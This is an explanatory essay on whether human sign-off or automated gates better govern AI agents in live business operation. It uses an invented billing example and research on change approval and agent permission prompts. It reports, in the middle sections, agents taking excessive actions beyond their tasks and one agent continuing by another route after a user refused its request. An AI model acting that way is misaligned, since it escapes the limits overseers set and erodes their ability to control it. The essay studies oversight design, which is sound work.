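A stop is justified only if it reduces that risk, and the best-known research on software approvals suggests that it often doesn't. DORA, a research group that is now part of Google Cloud, surveys people who build and run software. By the time of its *State of DevOps 2019* report (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019), DORA had collected data from over 31,000 professionals over six years. It groups respondents by how quickly and reliably their organisations deliver software.

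DORA's 2019 survey introduced separate measures for a light approval process that everyone understood and a formal one in which a senior manager or an outside board had to approve significant changes. Respondents with the formal process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The data also supported a possible explanation: extra approvals slow a team down, so it releases larger batches less often, and larger batches are riskier.

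The book *Accelerate* (2018), quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, had already reported that outside approval slowed delivery and had no correlation with the failure rate. (A sentence in the 2019 report calls the earlier correlation with failure rates "negative", which would mean fewer failures. This is probably a slip, since the same passage says earlier research found no such benefit.)

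The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Time spent waiting for approval counts towards the time a change takes to reach production, so slow approval lowers measured performance by definition. Poor performance may also lead organisations to adopt approval boards, since DORA observes that they often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. The finding on failure rates is harder for defenders of sign-off to explain, although it could also hide a benefit if troubled firms adopt boards and then improve to the average.

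The FCA's figures come from firms' own records of changes and incidents. Major changes, which generally get the most scrutiny, caused incidents 3.8% of the time, against 1.6% for all changes. Firms scrutinise the most complex changes, so the higher rate doesn't show that scrutiny is useless. But emergency changes, for which firms shorten some of the checks, caused new incidents 1.5% of the time. The FCA suggests that an incident may already have been open in some of those cases, which would make the figure too low.

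Firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for over a year had fewer incidents, and firms that frequently released small changes also did better. Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly reports that effective change management was associated with better availability, while sending every change to a board was not. This evidence counts against approving everything in the same way, but it is much less informative about a single decision on a new kind of risk.

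Some of this should carry over to agents. If Duarte takes a month to answer each request, the developers will save up a new model, a new tool and a new prompt and submit them together. If errors then rise, nobody will know which change caused them.

DORA's failure rates carry over less well. DORA now counts a deployment as failed if it needs immediate intervention, so a wrong discount that passes validation and turns up on a bill three weeks later would not count. DORA also studied repeated changes to software, whereas a loop's first move into live operation gives a program new authority over other people's records. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends peer review and automated checks for individual changes, with extra scrutiny for risky ones, but still gives boards a role in decisions that trade speed to market against business risk. The billing loop's first move is such a decision,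 unlike most later edits to its prompt.

DORA's newer reports concern AI that helps people write software. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 survey responses, found that greater use of AI was associated with faster but less stable delivery. In the 2024 report, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% more instability and slightly slower delivery.

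Both sides can cite these results. Google Cloud (2025) argues that more changes lead to instability without strong automated testing and fast feedback, which favours automation. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) says that testing and change approval both have to scale with the extra volume. According to InfoQ (2026), DORA's sample calculator assumes that AI raises the share of failed changes from 5% to 6%, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime, but this is a budgeting assumption, not a measurement. None of this work tests whether sign-off reduces failures by agents in live operation.

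### Can the signer judge the evidence?

Duarte can judge the loop without understanding the model, because she knows what a wrong bill costs and her file compares the loop with her own clerks for each error code. Stated criteria also help. AWS warns that approvers without an objective standard make inconsistent decisions.

The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without enough checking. The nearest recent evidence concerns users' approval of an agent's individual actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For instance,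 a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain anything.

 The conclusion of *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) is that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

Other studies reach similar conclusions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five commercial agents and warns that their reliance on asking the user makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too many permissions.

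A signer can face the same problem on a larger scale. A file that contains only "97% of tests passed" is about as informative as the name of a setup script. According to DORA, people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. Confidence is also a poor guide to whether a signer can judge a change. Board members in the FCA's sample were generally confident that they could assess and approve major changes, but these failed more than twice as often as changes overall.

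Still, Duarte decides about once a month, with time to read the file and send back questions, so she should be less fatigued than someone who answers prompts all day. None of these studies measured people in her position. The company could test her judgement with planted errors, as Weber and Taneja recommend for reviewers. The finance team might give her five practice files, two with a serious gap, such as a test set that leaves out the current tariffs. If she approved both flawed files, the company would learn that its gate was weak before any customer was harmed.

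### Can the signer refuse?

Duarte refused full operation and limited the agent to 20 records a day. She could do this because her clerks were still correcting the rest, so the company only gave up some savings.

People often approve actions they might have refused. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared ways of controlling an agent that tries to do more than its task requires. In one design, users wrote standing rules, some of which told the agent to ask first. The agents still carried out 148 excessive actions, 133 of which users had approved when asked. A person could therefore have stopped most of the failures in that design, although these figures don't give an approval rate because they leave out the requests that users refused.

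Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it respected the boundary.

In the FCA's sample, formal boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected nothing all year. Even a perfect board would probably approve most requests, since about 96% of the major changes that went live caused no incident. The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. The FCA's totals imply that an average firm made over 2,000 major changes in the year, or at least eight every working day. A board that saw them all could hardly have examined each one.

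A signer who can't refuse may also end up taking the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, a person who had little control over what happened can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Suppose the billing company has announced the launch and given the clerks notice before Duarte sees the file. She signs, and 300 customers get wrong bills. The record names her but not the managers who left her no alternative. Sign-off has made matters worse, because the company believed it had a safeguard and the record now points to the wrong cause.

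Sign-off, as defined here, requires the power to refuse, but the definition does little to help a signer who lacks that power, because the record of her signature looks the same as a record of real sign-off. The company has to make refusal a practical option. It can keep the old process running until after the decision, let the signer appeal to someone above an impatient manager, and record who set the deadline. It should also assign blame according to control, so that developers answer for faults they knew about and left out of the file, and the signer answers for the limits she chose. Counting refusals and narrowed approvals over a year would give some idea of whether signers can refuse in practice.

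### Does the approval stay valid?

An approval can name an exact version and expire on a set date, but the loop may change before then even if the company does nothing. The supplier may update the model, a tool may start to return different data, or customers may move to a new tariff. AWS lists one-time validation as a common mistake because it misses later declines in quality.

Most of the financial firms the FCA reviewed did not effectively track changes made by their suppliers. Supplier failures accounted for 18% of the incidents that regulated firms reported in 2019. Changes made by suppliers caused 22% of those incidents, or about 4% of all reported incidents. A company that pays an AI lab for access to a model depends on a supplier in the same way.

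Software can monitor some of this. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' program checks the evidence each time an agent asks to act. If a required document has expired or lost its trusted signature, and no equivalent document replaces it, an action that would have gone ahead goes to a person instead. The billing company could also run the loop every night on copies of 200 recent records that clerks have checked. If the harmful-error rate rose from 0.1% to 2%, the first night's test would almost certainly show an error. If it rose to only 0.5%, the test would show an error on 63% of nights, and an unchanged loop would still produce one on 18%.

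The signature therefore depends on automated checks to remain meaningful, which raises the question of whether the checks could do the job alone.

### The case for automated gates

An automated gate can test every version, including the small ones that no manager has time to read. A fixed rule gives the same result whether or not a deadline is near. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built their gate so that adding a permissive rule can never override a prohibition. It wrongly allowed nothing in their tests, but those tests were synthetic and resembled its own rules. Gates also keep releases small and frequent, a practice the DORA and FCA data support. About a third of the organisations with agents in VentureBeat's August survey already approve some changes on the basis of tests alone.

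The strongest argument is that quick detection and rollback after release can limit damage more than sign-off does. For example, a new version of the billing loop might make harmful errors in 2% of its 2,000 daily runs, producing 40 wrong records a day. If a signer stops half of such versions and the rest run for three days before anyone notices, the average damage is 60 wrong records per faulty version. A signer who stopped 90% of them would reduce that to 12. A gate that lets every such version through, but detects the fault and restores the previous version within two hours, allows about three.

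The result reverses if no alert covers the fault. Wrong discounts that pass validation would not trigger a rollback, so the gate would allow all 120 wrong records, while the signer would still allow an average of 60. A company can use both the gate and a signer.

Fast rollback doesn't repair damaged records, and it has other limits. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports that AI-driven changes break more often and take teams longer to fix, although CircleCI sells tools for this problem. A gate can also block good work, as IACDM's did. Somebody has to choose the gate's rules, and whoever sets the required pass rate also decides how many failures to accept. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues say that their program enforces decisions an organisation has already made and leaves responsibility for those decisions with people.

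### When each side is right

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Dangerous actions are forbidden, low-risk ones run automatically, and a person decides the rest. The choice between a gate and a signature also depends on how soon someone would notice a fault, because a rollback can't start until then. The table applies all three conditions to invented changes at the billing company.

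| Proposed change | Can the company undo a mistake? | Likely time to detection | Worst plausible outcome | Better protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded notes to the clerks' queue | Yes | Minutes | Some confusion | Automated gate |
| Missing tax codes on all records | Yes, before invoicing | A day, with sampling | Many bills to correct | Signature on the limits, then automated gates for new versions |
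| Corrections to discounts | Partly | Up to a month | Hundreds of overcharged customers | Signature, after more shadow running |
| Refunds of up to $20, capped at $200 a day | Rarely | A day | A loss of $200 a day | Signature on the cap, then automated gates |
| Write access to the whole customer table | Only from a backup | Minutes | Damage to every customer's record | Refusal, or approval of each use |

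Automated gates work best where mistakes are visible, small and easy to reverse, and requiring a signature there mostly adds delay. A signature is worth requiring where a fault could stay hidden or where one mistake could do more harm than the company can repair. In the worst cases a signature isn't enough either, and the signer should refuse permission. A company can move a change from one group to another by limiting the harm a mistake could do. The cap on refunds, for example, makes the worst outcome small enough to leave individual versions to a gate.

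When a loop first goes live, there is no earlier live version to restore. For the billing company, rolling back means returning the work to the clerks, which it could do within a day while they are still employed. Once it has dismissed them, it can't roll back, so the decision to dismiss them needs sign-off at least as much as the decision to switch on the loop.
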